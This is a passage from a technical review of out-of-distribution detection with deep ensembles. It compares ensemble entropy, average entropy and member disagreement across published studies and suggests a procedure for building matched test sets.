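*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses all five of the ImageNet sets in the table and adds handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and a COVID dataset. It lists these as semantic shift and reports covariate shift separately, using corrupted images, renditions and the ImageNet-ES variant. The digits and clothing differ from ImageNet in appearance as well as in class, so the "semantic" label describes only part of the shift. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and the older ImageNet-O.

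Some papers also use full-spectrum tests, including *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). *TASTE* (2026) covers new classes, corruptions, geometric changes and adversarial examples, and finds that detection performance varies substantially with the type of shift. Papers have thus moved towards reporting several kinds of shift, but contaminated test sets remain common even though cleaned versions exist. Bitterwolf and colleagues released 2,715 checked images from eleven older sets, and *Combine and Conquer* (2024) reports results on clean subsets.

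### A matching procedure

For a cat-dog ensemble and a test of new-class detection, the evidence above supports the following procedure:

1. **State the one difference under test.** Here it is the class. Changes in appearance need a separate test.
2. **Take both sets from one collection.** The simplest way is to hold some classes out of training and use them as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* notes that this keeps covariate shift small but leaves fewer classes on each side.
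3. **Inspect every OOD image for cats and dogs, including the background.** Remove unclear cases, and do this without looking at the ensemble's scores. Report how many images were removed.
4. **Match the original files, then process them identically.** Saving everything at one size and compression level isn't enough, because it can't restore detail that a small or heavily compressed original has already lost.
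5. **Compare framing and object counts.** If airplanes fill 80% of the frame and cats fill 30%, choose subsets in which the two are closer.
6. **Match difficulty using people, not the ensemble.** Human labellers can rate how clearly each image shows its object. Matching on the ensemble's own uncertainty would remove the very separation that the test should measure.
7. **Run two controls.** Compare the ID set with cats and dogs from another source, and score the real test sets with untrained networks. An AUROC far from 0.5 in the first control shows that source or appearance can move the score. In the second, it may also reflect colours that come with the class, such as blue sky behind airplanes, so it is a reason to inspect the images, not proof of a bad match.
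8. **Report AUROC for each OOD class as well as the average**, since a detector can do well on average and still accept nearly every fur seal.

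## Does disagreement between members carry the signal?

An AUROC computed on well-matched test sets measures how well an ensemble separates new classes from known ones, but it doesn't show which part of the score produces the separation. If the score is ensemble entropy, the separation could come from average entropy, mutual information or both.

Ensemble members often disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which fits the usual intuition that training leaves them free to do so. That intuition also includes the claim that their disagreement carries information missing from their average uncertainty. For ordinary deep ensembles, most of the evidence is against this second claim.

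### Five networks and nine unfamiliar sets

Xia and Bouganis tested the intuition directly in 2022. They trained five ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional architecture, on ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Their averaged prediction was wrong on 16.28% of familiar images, compared with 19.01% for a typical member.

The nine OOD sets ranged from ImageNet photographs of similar but absent classes (Near-ImageNet-200) to plants, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos, microscope images of tissue and random noise. These are the means over all nine:

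| Score | Networks used | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 85.98% | 62.12% |
| Energy | 1 | 88.56% | 47.71% |
| Ensemble entropy | 5 | 88.21% | 57.97% |
| Average entropy | 5 | 88.07% | 57.48% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.46% | 78.84% |
| Average energy | 5 | 90.16% | 43.38% |

Mutual information, which takes five networks to compute, did worse than the entropy of a single network. Average entropy, which ignores whether the members choose the same class, scored within 0.14 points of ensemble entropy, which accounts for it. If disagreement were the main source of the ensemble's advantage, removing it should have lowered performance more.

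The AUROCs for four of the sets show where mutual information fell behind:

| OOD set | Entropy, one network | Average entropy | Ensemble entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 78.18% | 79.75% | 79.70% | 77.94% |
| Caltech-45 (objects) | 86.13% | 88.22% | 88.15% | 83.75% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 86.21% | 88.29% | 88.14% | 83.46% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 89.64% | 91.67% | 91.05% | 81.97% |

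Near-ImageNet-200 is the best matched of these sets because its images come from the same collection as the familiar ones. On this set, mutual information was 0.24 points below a single network's entropy, well within the variation between the five networks. On iNaturalist, mutual information was 7.67 points below entropy, and its FPR@95 was 90.05%, close to the 95% expected from a random score. The failure is clearest where the unfamiliar images also come from another source, and the matched test gives weaker evidence against disagreement than the mean does.

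### Why mutual information fell behind

The gap between average entropy and mutual information widens down the table, from 1.8 points to 9.7, as average entropy gets better at detecting the unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to the fact that average entropy limits how high mutual information can be. The members were individually unsure on most of the unfamiliar images.

A made-up example with two members shows how this can reverse a ranking. A familiar photograph shows a dog that could be either of two similar breeds. One member gives the breeds probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9), so average entropy is 0.325 and mutual information is 0.368. For an unfamiliar photograph, each member spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, nine of which are the same for both members. Average entropy is 2.303, but mutual information is only 0.069. Mutual information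 therefore ranks the dog as more unfamiliar than the second photograph, while average entropy ranks them correctly.

Mutual information could still help as a supplement if it were higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones with the same average entropy. Xia and Bouganis plotted its distribution at each level of average entropy and found little difference between the two groups. Textures was a partial exception, where mutual information was slightly higher at a given average entropy and ensemble entropy detected its images better than average entropy did. Mutual information also varied much less than average entropy, so adding it to average entropy barely changed the ranking of images.

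### Averaging cancels different mistakes

If disagreement doesn't explain why five networks beat one, averaging might. Xia and Bouganis propose that each member is itself a detector, that members make mistakes on different images, and that averaging their scores cancels some of those mistakes.

Suppose two members of a cat-dog ensemble have these entropies:

| Image | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average |
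|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| First airplane | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second airplane | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Member 1 wrongly ranks the dog as more unfamiliar than the first airplane, and member 2 wrongly ranks the cat as more unfamiliar than the second airplane. Each member ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The average of their scores ranks all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1. None of these rankings uses the members' chosen classes.

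Diversity still matters in this account, but the members only need to differ in which images they misjudge across the test set. They need not contradict one another on any particular image. A developer can therefore want diverse members without having a reason to use their disagreement as the score.

Xia and Bouganis also give a mathematical argument for averaging the members' uncertainties. They linearly rescale each member's uncertainty into a probability that the input is OOD, and measure error by the logarithmic loss, −ln of the probability given to the correct answer. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average of the members' losses. For example, if two members give an airplane OOD probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, and its loss is 0.511.

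This guarantee compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best one. It also concerns the logarithmic loss, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The argument therefore makes the proposed explanation plausible but does not prove that an ensemble must have a higher AUROC.

The results for energy are stronger evidence that the ensemble's advantage comes from averaging detectors. If it does, averaging a better detector should give a better ensemble. Energy beat entropy on single networks, and averaging it over five networks raised its mean AUROC from 88.56% to 90.16%, the best result in the study. A single network scored by energy even did slightly better on average than all five scored by ensemble entropy.

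Average energy did best across many kinds of shift, but it was worse than average entropy at detecting new classes from the same collection. On Near-ImageNet-200, its AUROC was 77.60%, compared with 79.75% for average entropy.

### Disagreement between images with equal uncertainty

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) tests the second claim with a different measure and a different kind of shift. It defines the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. With this definition, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions, just as ensemble entropy equals average entropy plus mutual information.

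The experiments used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The OOD images all belonged to classes in the training data. Some came from re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some were small ImageNet photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and some were corrupted copies of the original test images.

Variance was higher on the shifted images than on the familiar ones, as expected. But the members were also more uncertain on average, so Abe and colleagues compared shifted and familiar images with the same average uncertainty. The difference in variance then shrank to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant, and this held across the architectures and datasets they tried.

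Suppose that, in both sets, variance is 0.01 for images members are confident about and 0.10 for images they are unsure about. If members are unsure about 10% of the familiar images and 40% of the shifted ones, mean variance more than doubles, from 0.019 for the familiar set to 0.046 for the shifted set. But an operator who already knows that members are unsure about an image learns nothing more from its variance about which set it came from.

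Xia and Bouganis found nearly the same pattern for new classes, and Abe and colleagues found it for known classes with a changed source or appearance. Because the results agree across both kinds of shift, they are less likely to be an accident of one set of images.

### Could one larger network do the same?

If an ensemble's benefit doesn't depend on having several predictions for each input, one larger network might provide it too. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of ResNet-18s with a single, wider network that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18.

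The improvements were strongly correlated, at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on its re-collected version. A similar comparison using VGG-11, an older architecture, gave 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on the shifted images. Prediction variance equals the improvement in Brier score that an ensemble makes over its average member, so these results suggest that members disagree most on images that a small network handles badly and a larger one handles better, which can be familiar or unfamiliar.

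A correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 still leaves between one third and two thirds of the variation unexplained, so the ensemble and the wider network don't improve on exactly the same images. Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles and single networks showed the same relation between performance on familiar data and performance on shifted data, whether measured by accuracy, calibration or two other measures of prediction quality. An ensemble improved on shifted images by about as much as its improvement on familiar images would predict.

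These comparisons measure how well models classify shifted images of known classes. They don't establish that a larger network would match an ensemble's AUROC at detecting new classes. Showing that would require comparing detection scores on matched test sets between an ensemble and a single network of equal accuracy.

### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Schweighofer and colleagues compared the measures more broadly in their 2024 paper. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. For each training dataset, they used the other three and LSUN, a collection of scene images, as OOD data, giving 16 pairs.

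The two best scores on average were ensemble entropy and average entropy plus the expected pairwise KL divergence. The second gives disagreement more weight. Measures of disagreement alone generally did worse than total uncertainty or average entropy, and one of them came first on only one dataset pair, Tiny ImageNet against SVHN. Tests with two other architectures gave consistent results.

The second score's success shows that including disagreement need not hurt detection. Disagreement fails mainly when it is used instead of the members' own uncertainty.

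Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that average entropy may do well because these datasets contain little label noise. When familiar images are clear, high average entropy usually means that an image is unfamiliar. If many familiar images were ambiguous, like scans on which doctors disagree, they would also have high average entropy, and a detector that used it would raise more false alarms. Disagreement between members might then work better, but the tests on clear photographs don't show whether it would.

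### The number of classes may matter

The difference between entropy and disagreement varies a good deal from study to study. Țifrea and colleagues scored ordinary five-member ensembles by ensemble entropy and by average pairwise disagreement:

| Familiar classes | ID and OOD sets | Ensemble entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two halves of CIFAR-10's classes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
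| 5 | Two halves of SVHN's digits | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 10 | CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 10 | SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50 | Two halves of CIFAR-100's classes | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 100 | CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.84 | 0.79 |

With five or ten classes, the two scores are almost equal. The gap is largest with 100 classes, and Xia and Bouganis found a similar gap, 4.75 points, in their 200-class experiment.

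This may be because extra classes let average entropy vary more, while disagreement among five members is still capped. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the one pair of datasets on which Schweighofer and colleagues saw a disagreement measure win had Tiny ImageNet, with its 200 classes, as the familiar set. The datasets and networks in this comparison also differ.

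The 2022 result may extend only partly to problems with few classes. Mutual information will probably not fail as badly on a ten-class problem as it did on ImageNet-200. The split sets also show that disagreement can detect new classes about as well as entropy when the known and new classes come from the same dataset.

### Where disagreement did better

ImageNet-O was the clear exception among the nine sets that Xia and Bouganis used. Mutual information performed best on it, while ensemble entropy had its lowest AUROC of the nine, 79.17%. ImageNet-O's pictures of unknown objects were selected because a trained ResNet gave confident predictions on them. Selecting for confidence removes many of the images that entropy would catch.

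Xia and Bouganis suggest that their ensemble members were also individually more confident on these images, which made strong disagreement possible. They point to a similar effect in machine translation, where measures of diversity detected when models confidently copied a foreign sentence instead of translating it.

The way ImageNet-O's images were selected makes it unfair to entropy as a general comparison of scores, but it is still a useful test because confident mistakes are the ones a safety check most needs to catch. Disagreement can catch an image that fooled one network if the others don't share its mistake.

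Corrupted images are another exception. Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well uncertainty measures distinguish clean CIFAR-10 test images from copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Measures of disagreement did better than ensemble entropy and average entropy at intermediate severities. At the highest severity, all three types of measure did about equally well.

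One possible explanation is that moderate corruption changes some members' predictions before it lowers the confidence of all of them. One network might confidently classify a blurred horse as a horse while another confidently classifies it as a deer, and a heavier blur might leave both with low confidence. The AUROCs are consistent with this, but they don't separate changes in the members' confidence from changes in their predicted classes. The images also show familiar classes, so the result supports using disagreement to detect changes in appearance, but not to detect new classes.

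### Where differences between members come from

In the standard explanation of why members differ, training moves downhill through a landscape where each point is one setting of the network's parameters and the height is the training loss. The landscape has many valleys, so networks that start in different places and see the examples in a different order can end in different ones. Abe and colleagues attribute the diversity of deep ensembles to this randomness combined with a non-convex loss, meaning one whose surface is not a single bowl. Xia and Bouganis likewise treat the members as samples from different peaks of the probability distribution over parameters, in contrast to approximations that explore only the area around one solution.

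The theory explains how two networks can fit the same training data and still behave differently elsewhere, but different parameters don't guarantee useful disagreement. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes a network's parameters without changing any of its predictions. Țifrea and colleagues trained small networks from different random starts on two-dimensional data and found that the resulting classifiers looked strikingly similar.

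This problem is worse when the members share most of the layers of a pretrained network. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and trained only its last two layers for each member. Five members that differed only in their seeds gave an average of 1.05 distinct answers to an ImageNet photograph of a familiar class and 1.23 to an OpenImages photograph of an unknown class.

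The landscape picture also suggests why training a single layer should leave even less diversity. With fixed features, the ordinary classification loss for one linear layer is convex, so all members descend into the same basin. The researchers use this to explain why their ensemble, which was trained to disagree, improved when they trained two layers instead of one. Its AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.941 on OpenImages and from 0.964 to 0.977 on iNaturalist.

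### Training members to disagree

If ordinary members are too alike, a developer can reward disagreement during training. But it is hard to make the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs while still agreeing on familiar ones.

Țifrea and colleagues use the unlabelled batch described earlier to train each member to give the new classes a different label. The choice of score then matters much more. For ordinary ensembles, ensemble entropy averaged 0.87 over the six pairs in the table above and pairwise disagreement 0.86. For the ensembles trained to disagree, ensemble entropy fell to 0.77 while pairwise disagreement rose to 0.94.

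With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, ensemble entropy had an AUROC of 0.36, below chance, while disagreement's AUROC rounded to 1.00. The training method may explain the difference. If five members confidently give an unfamiliar image five different labels, the entropy of their averaged prediction is ln 5, or about 1.61. A familiar image can have higher entropy if the members are unsure among many of the 100 classes. Disagreement still separates the two images because the members give similar predictions for the familiar one.

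These results don't show that disagreement would work this well on an unexpected kind of input. In the main experiments, half of the unlabelled batch belonged to the new classes, and the test images came from the same distribution as the batch. An ordinary ensemble is trained without this information.

A fairer comparison is with a single network that Țifrea and colleagues trained to separate the labelled training images from the same unlabelled batch. On the splits of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this network had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.85 and 0.66, while a three-member ensemble trained to disagree had 0.95, 0.89 and 0.81. So disagreement made better use of the batch when the new classes resembled the old ones. Both methods were almost perfect when the new images came from a different dataset.

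### Disagreement without examples of new classes

The ImageNet ensembles in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* don't need a batch of new classes. For a pair of members, let ŷ be the class that the first member predicts, and let p and q be the probabilities that the two members give it. The training adds the loss

−ln [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

which is 1.71 when p and q are both 0.9, and 0.20 when one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1. The loss therefore rewards the members for contradicting each other. Training applies it most strongly to training images that the ensemble classifies badly, and the ordinary classification loss keeps pulling the members towards the correct labels.

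The detection score takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class and averages these over the classes. If all members are certain, the score is proportional to the number of distinct answers. If all members are identical, it is the same for every input and can't detect anything. The table compares this diversity score with the largest probability in the averaged prediction, using AUROC for ensembles of five:

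| How the members differ | Score | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | Averaged confidence | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Random seeds only | Diversity | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Different training settings | Averaged confidence | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Different training settings | Diversity | 0.849 | 0.926 | 0.889 |
| Trained to disagree on hard images | Averaged confidence | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
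| Trained to disagree on hard images | Diversity | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The diversity score is close to chance on the two sets of new classes when members differ only in their seeds, but it is the best score when members are trained to disagree. It then beats the strongest conventional alternative, averaged confidence from members trained with varied settings, by 0.8 points on iNaturalist, 1.8 on OpenImages and 3.3 on severely corrupted images.

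Those gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers report the ensemble that did best on the OOD sets for each kind of shift. They also came with the loss of classification accuracy already described, although that loss isn't inevitable. An older method, A2D ("Agree to Disagree"), trained members to disagree on unlabelled paintings and cartoons from ImageNet-R. With the diversity score, it reached 0.971 on iNaturalist and 0.939 on OpenImages, and its accuracy was 85.2%, only 0.2 points below a single model's.

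### A 2026 test on satellite images

The most recent comparison comes from *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026). It used two spiking networks, a transformer called Spikformer and a convolutional ResNet-19. The units of spiking networks communicate in brief pulses and can save energy on suitable hardware. The familiar data were EuroSAT satellite images in ten land-use classes, and the OOD data included two other collections of overhead images, UCM and AID.

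A conventional ensemble runs several complete networks. To save computation, Anumasa and colleagues attached five small classifiers, called heads, to each of three fixed networks, which gives 15 predictions per image. Heads attached to the same network receive the same features, labels and training objective, so they tend to learn the same answers. The team therefore trained the heads to classify clear images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones.

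Blur was chosen for the training after nine alterations were tested on an ordinary ensemble of five Spikformers. The ensemble's mutual information was 0.023 on clear images, 0.033 on images rotated by 90 degrees and 0.288 under the strongest blur. The training needed no OOD images and hardly affected accuracy, which was 98.30% for Spikformer, compared with 98.44% for five separate networks.

| Architecture | Ensemble | UCM: entropy | UCM: mutual information | AID: entropy | AID: mutual information |
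|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer | Five networks | 95.51% | 95.18% | 96.19% | 95.64% |
| Spikformer | Ordinary heads | 95.60% | 93.25% | 96.55% | 94.40% |
| Spikformer | Heads trained to disagree | 97.51% | 95.97% | 97.68% | 96.45% |
| ResNet-19 | Five networks | 92.28% | 91.84% | 93.22% | 92.85% |
| ResNet-19 | Ordinary heads | 91.69% | 91.34% | 93.00% | 92.55% |
| ResNet-19 | Heads trained to disagree | 92.48% | 92.68% | 93.51% | 92.92% |

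Training for disagreement improved the AUROC of mutual information in all four comparisons with ordinary heads. But it also improved ensemble entropy, which remained the better score in 11 of the table's 12 comparisons. For the two ordinary ensembles of five networks, the two scores differed by at most 0.55 points, which fits the earlier evidence that mutual information does relatively well when there are few classes.

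The improvement was less reliable at a fixed threshold. On one set of images from elsewhere in the world, ResNet-19 heads trained to disagree had a slightly higher AUROC for mutual information than five separate networks (90.58% against 90.44%), but a worse FPR@95 (39.48% against 31.15%).

That set's land-use classes overlap with EuroSAT's, so it mainly tests a change of source or appearance. UCM and AID images also come from different collections than EuroSAT's, and heads that learned to disagree on blurred images may respond to differences in sharpness. The study is good evidence that training can create disagreement that separates these collections, but weaker evidence about new classes.

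Together, this study and the 2024 ImageNet study extend the comparison beyond the convolutional networks of 2022. Neither study trained several large transformers from start to finish on hundreds of classes, so it is still uncertain whether mutual information would fall as far behind in such an ensemble.

### When confident members conflict

Disagreement works best when members give confident answers that conflict. The selection process for ImageNet-O favours images that classifiers get wrong with high confidence, and training an ensemble to disagree directly rewards conflicting answers. In both cases, averaging the members' entropies is a poor way to detect out-of-distribution inputs because each member looks certain.

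The evidence for intermediate corruption is less clear. In the diagnostic test by Anumasa and colleagues, the average entropy of the five ordinary Spikformers, calculated as ensemble entropy minus mutual information, rose from about 0.05 on clear images to 0.36 under weak blur and 0.46 under strong blur. Mutual information rose from 0.02 to 0.20 and then 0.29. Because both kept rising, these averages don't show a stage at which members disagreed while remaining confident. Individual images may have gone through such a stage, but checking this would require following each image through every level of blur.

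A developer can't choose between the scores by checking how they rank familiar images, because scores that rank those images alike may flag different unfamiliar inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues found that ensemble entropy and average entropy ranked CIFAR-10 test images in almost the same order, but that the rankings of most measures differed on LSUN. For ordinary ensembles with many classes, average entropy and ensemble entropy have done better than mutual information in published tests. For an ensemble trained to disagree, the developer has to test both disagreement and entropy scores, since Țifrea and colleagues found a large advantage for disagreement and Anumasa and colleagues usually found a small one for entropy.

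## Why can an ensemble be certain about an unfamiliar input?

The average entropy and the disagreement of a cat-dog ensemble measure only doubt about whether the answer is "cat" or "dog". Both are low for an airplane if its features lead every member to answer "dog" with confidence.

Li and colleagues build a general argument on this point by distinguishing label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label applies, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier's outputs express label uncertainty, but detection requires OOD uncertainty, so they conclude that no better scoring formula can fix the approach. The conference version, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025), is a position paper.

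### Two different probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the quantity that a detector should ideally compute. If π is the share of incoming inputs that are OOD, then

P(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / [π p(x | OOD) + (1 − π) p(x | ID)]

A classifier estimates P(y | x, ID), the probability of each label y given that x is in-distribution, rather than P(OOD | x), the probability that x is out-of-distribution. Its training doesn't require it to learn p(x | ID), which describes how common an input like x is among in-distribution inputs, and it has no examples from which to learn p(x | OOD). A dog and an airplane can therefore get the same label probabilities even though P(OOD | x) is very different for each.

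A better classifier might spread its probability evenly when an input is unfamiliar. An informal note by Andreas Kirsch (2021) takes a rule for this from earlier work, where K is the number of classes:

P(y | x) = P(ID | x) × P(y | x, ID) + P(OOD | x) × 1/K

Suppose a cat-dog classifier follows this rule perfectly. It assigns (0.5, 0.5) to a photo of an airplane because the photo is certainly OOD. It also assigns (0.5, 0.5) to a photo that is certainly ID but could equally show a cat or a dog. No score computed from those probabilities can separate the two photos.

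The note also points out that disagreement can become a worse detector when each member's probabilities reflect uncertainty better, because members agree whenever they all spread probability evenly across the classes.

### Familiar images that look unfamiliar

ImageNet assigns one label to each photograph, but many photographs show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-label images and scored them with five single networks, from a small ResNet-18 to DINOv2, a very large vision transformer. On average, the networks were much more uncertain about these images than about other familiar ones. The AUROC for distinguishing the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, whose new classes come from the same source as ImageNet's, was only about 0.6. Yang and colleagues had measured about 0.80 on ImageNet-OOD with the largest softmax probability, but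 they used the full range of familiar images and different networks.

Mistakes in the training labels can have a similar effect. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined single classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data. In the pooled results, 93.2% of their errors on familiar images were low-confidence. The energy scores of these misclassified images overlapped with those of OOD images, so a detector would confuse the two.

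Mutual information may not avoid this problem, even though members that are all unsure between the same two labels don't disagree. The best evidence comes from *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, in which Kirsch (2024) trained ensembles of ten small networks on clean MNIST digits. For the narrowest networks, mean mutual information was 0.040 on clean digits, 0.183 on Dirty-MNIST, which includes ambiguous digits, and 0.228 on pictures of clothing. The members disagreed about Dirty-MNIST nearly as much as about clothing. But they had trained only on clean digits, so the ambiguous digits were partly unfamiliar too. Members trained on ambiguous digits as well might have learned to agree that those digits were ambiguous.

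### Unfamiliar images that look familiar

Li and colleagues show the opposite error in LeNet-5, a very small network they trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks. The network confidently classified clear photographs of dogs as trucks. Its confidence on the dogs was so similar to its confidence on real trucks that no threshold could separate the two.

They found the same problem in networks trained on ImageNet, where every logit-based score had an AUROC of about 0.5 on the "Striped" class of the Textures collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues had noticed zebras in that class, and these could explain part of the result, which makes the example weaker.

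Their broader test used 14 single models and three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the largest softmax probability and over 60% for the largest logit, the entropy and the energy. Stronger models did better. With the softmax score, a ResNet-18 accepted 83.2% of the ImageNet-OOD images, while the largest DINOv2 model accepted 56.2%.

Results on a later benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), suggest that stronger models still haven't solved the problem. The benchmark takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set, which limits differences in source between familiar and unfamiliar images. With the best of 21 detectors for each model, FPR@95 was 80.2% for a ResNet-50 and 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, the lowest among the supervised models. The DINOv3-7B result came from a score based on distances between features, so the failures aren't confined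 to scores based on logits.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART had learned the task from the varied Multi-NLI collection, and the OOD set, SNLI, consisted of sentences about image captions. The detectors accepted at least 95% of the SNLI pairs, which is no better than a random score. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs only in source and style, so a detector of new classes should accept its pairs. The result is a failure only if the goal is to detect the change of source.

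### What averaging cannot cancel

None of the 14 models was a deep ensemble. Whether an ensemble makes the same errors depends on how far its members share them.

Suppose each member's uncertainty score contains an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of M scores then has an error variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

With ρ = 0.2, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.36σ². With ρ = 0.8, it reduces the variance only to 0.84σ², and no number of members can bring it below 0.8σ², because averaging does not reduce the error that the members share.

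Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make a similar division for models that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. A member's reducible loss is the part of its prediction error that a perfect model would avoid. Averaged over the members, it splits exactly:

members' mean reducible loss = loss removed by combining the members + reducible loss of the ensemble

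They call the two parts on the right visible and invisible. The visible part, or spread, comes from differences between the members. The invisible part includes every error the members share.

Suppose two possible tokens are equally likely. If one ensemble member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9), each has a reducible loss of 0.511. Averaging their log probabilities and renormalizing gives (0.5, 0.5), which removes the loss entirely, so all of it was visible in the members' disagreement. If both members predict (0.9, 0.1), each has the same loss, but none of it is visible because they agree.

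### Does more training data weaken the signal?

Li and colleagues also argue that a better measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve the problem. They reason that with unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but the model could still be given unfamiliar inputs such as airplanes. Epistemic uncertainty and OOD uncertainty must therefore be different quantities, and epistemic uncertainty should become less useful for detection as the training set grows.

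In their experiment, they kept the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and trained one linear layer on top to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. They then used a Laplace approximation to place a Gaussian distribution around the layer's trained parameters, averaged the predictions over this distribution, and scored inputs by the largest probability. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single layer with no distribution over its parameters.

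The experiment's result depends on all the predictions using the same features, whereas the members of a deep ensemble each learn their own. For a single linear layer with a suitable prior, enough data will determine one set of parameters. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that epistemic uncertainty in such a model shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of training examples N grows, and that this guarantee fails for networks with more parameters than the data can determine. One member of a deep ensemble might separate cats from dogs by their ears and another by their snouts. If both rules work on every cat and dog, more photographs of cats and dogs won't rule out either one, and the members could go on disagreeing about an airplane.

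Rosso and colleagues trained deep ensembles of classifiers on parts of CIFAR-10 and found that the ensembles' uncertainty followed a power law in the amount of training data. They conclude that datasets are typically too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. Even a Laplace approximation didn't always behave as it did in the three-class experiment. When they fine-tuned the language model Phi-2, its uncertainty stayed flat however much of the fine-tuning data they used, which they attribute to the vast amount of data it was originally trained on. However, these experiments measure the level of uncertainty, while a detector needs uncertainty to differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

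In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, varying the width of the networks and the number of training images. They then measured how well they could use mutual information to detect images of house numbers from SVHN.

| | Few training images | Many training images |
|---|---|---|
| Large networks | AUROC below 0.5 | Detection works well |
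| Small networks | No such failure reported | AUROC below 0.5 |

Li and colleagues predict that more data weakens epistemic uncertainty as a detector. This held for small networks, but for large ones more data turned a failing detector into a working one. Fellaji and Pennerath couldn't explain why small networks trained on plenty of data disagreed less about house numbers (SVHN) than about familiar photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks were fully connected, which makes them poor image classifiers by current standards, and SVHN isn't a matched test set for CIFAR-10. So the prediction doesn't hold for deep ensembles in general, but there is little evidence on how modern ones behave.

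### Does disagreement collapse in larger models?

Fellaji and Pennerath found that larger networks disagreed less for MNIST, although they might be expected to disagree more because they can fit the same data in more ways. Kirsch proposes an explanation.

Suppose each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble, and its prediction is the average of its networks' predictions. As these inner ensembles grow, their averages approach the same prediction, so disagreement between members vanishes even though the networks inside each one still differ. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may resemble an inner ensemble because it averages over many internal units. If so, the members of an ordinary ensemble would also disagree less as they get wider.

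He tested the explicit version with 24 small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided into groups of between one and twelve. As the groups got larger, mutual information on SVHN fell and its AUROC slowly declined. Part of this may be due to the design, because larger groups also meant fewer groups, and with only two groups the mutual information cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69.

For wide networks, Kirsch compared ensembles of ten trained on MNIST, with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set:

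| Relative width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Disagreement about clothing fell by half, yet detection improved slightly. Disagreement about digits fell further, to about a quarter of its original level, and AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. A large drop in disagreement therefore does not necessarily make detection worse, but it would still matter to an operator who kept an old threshold after switching to wider networks.

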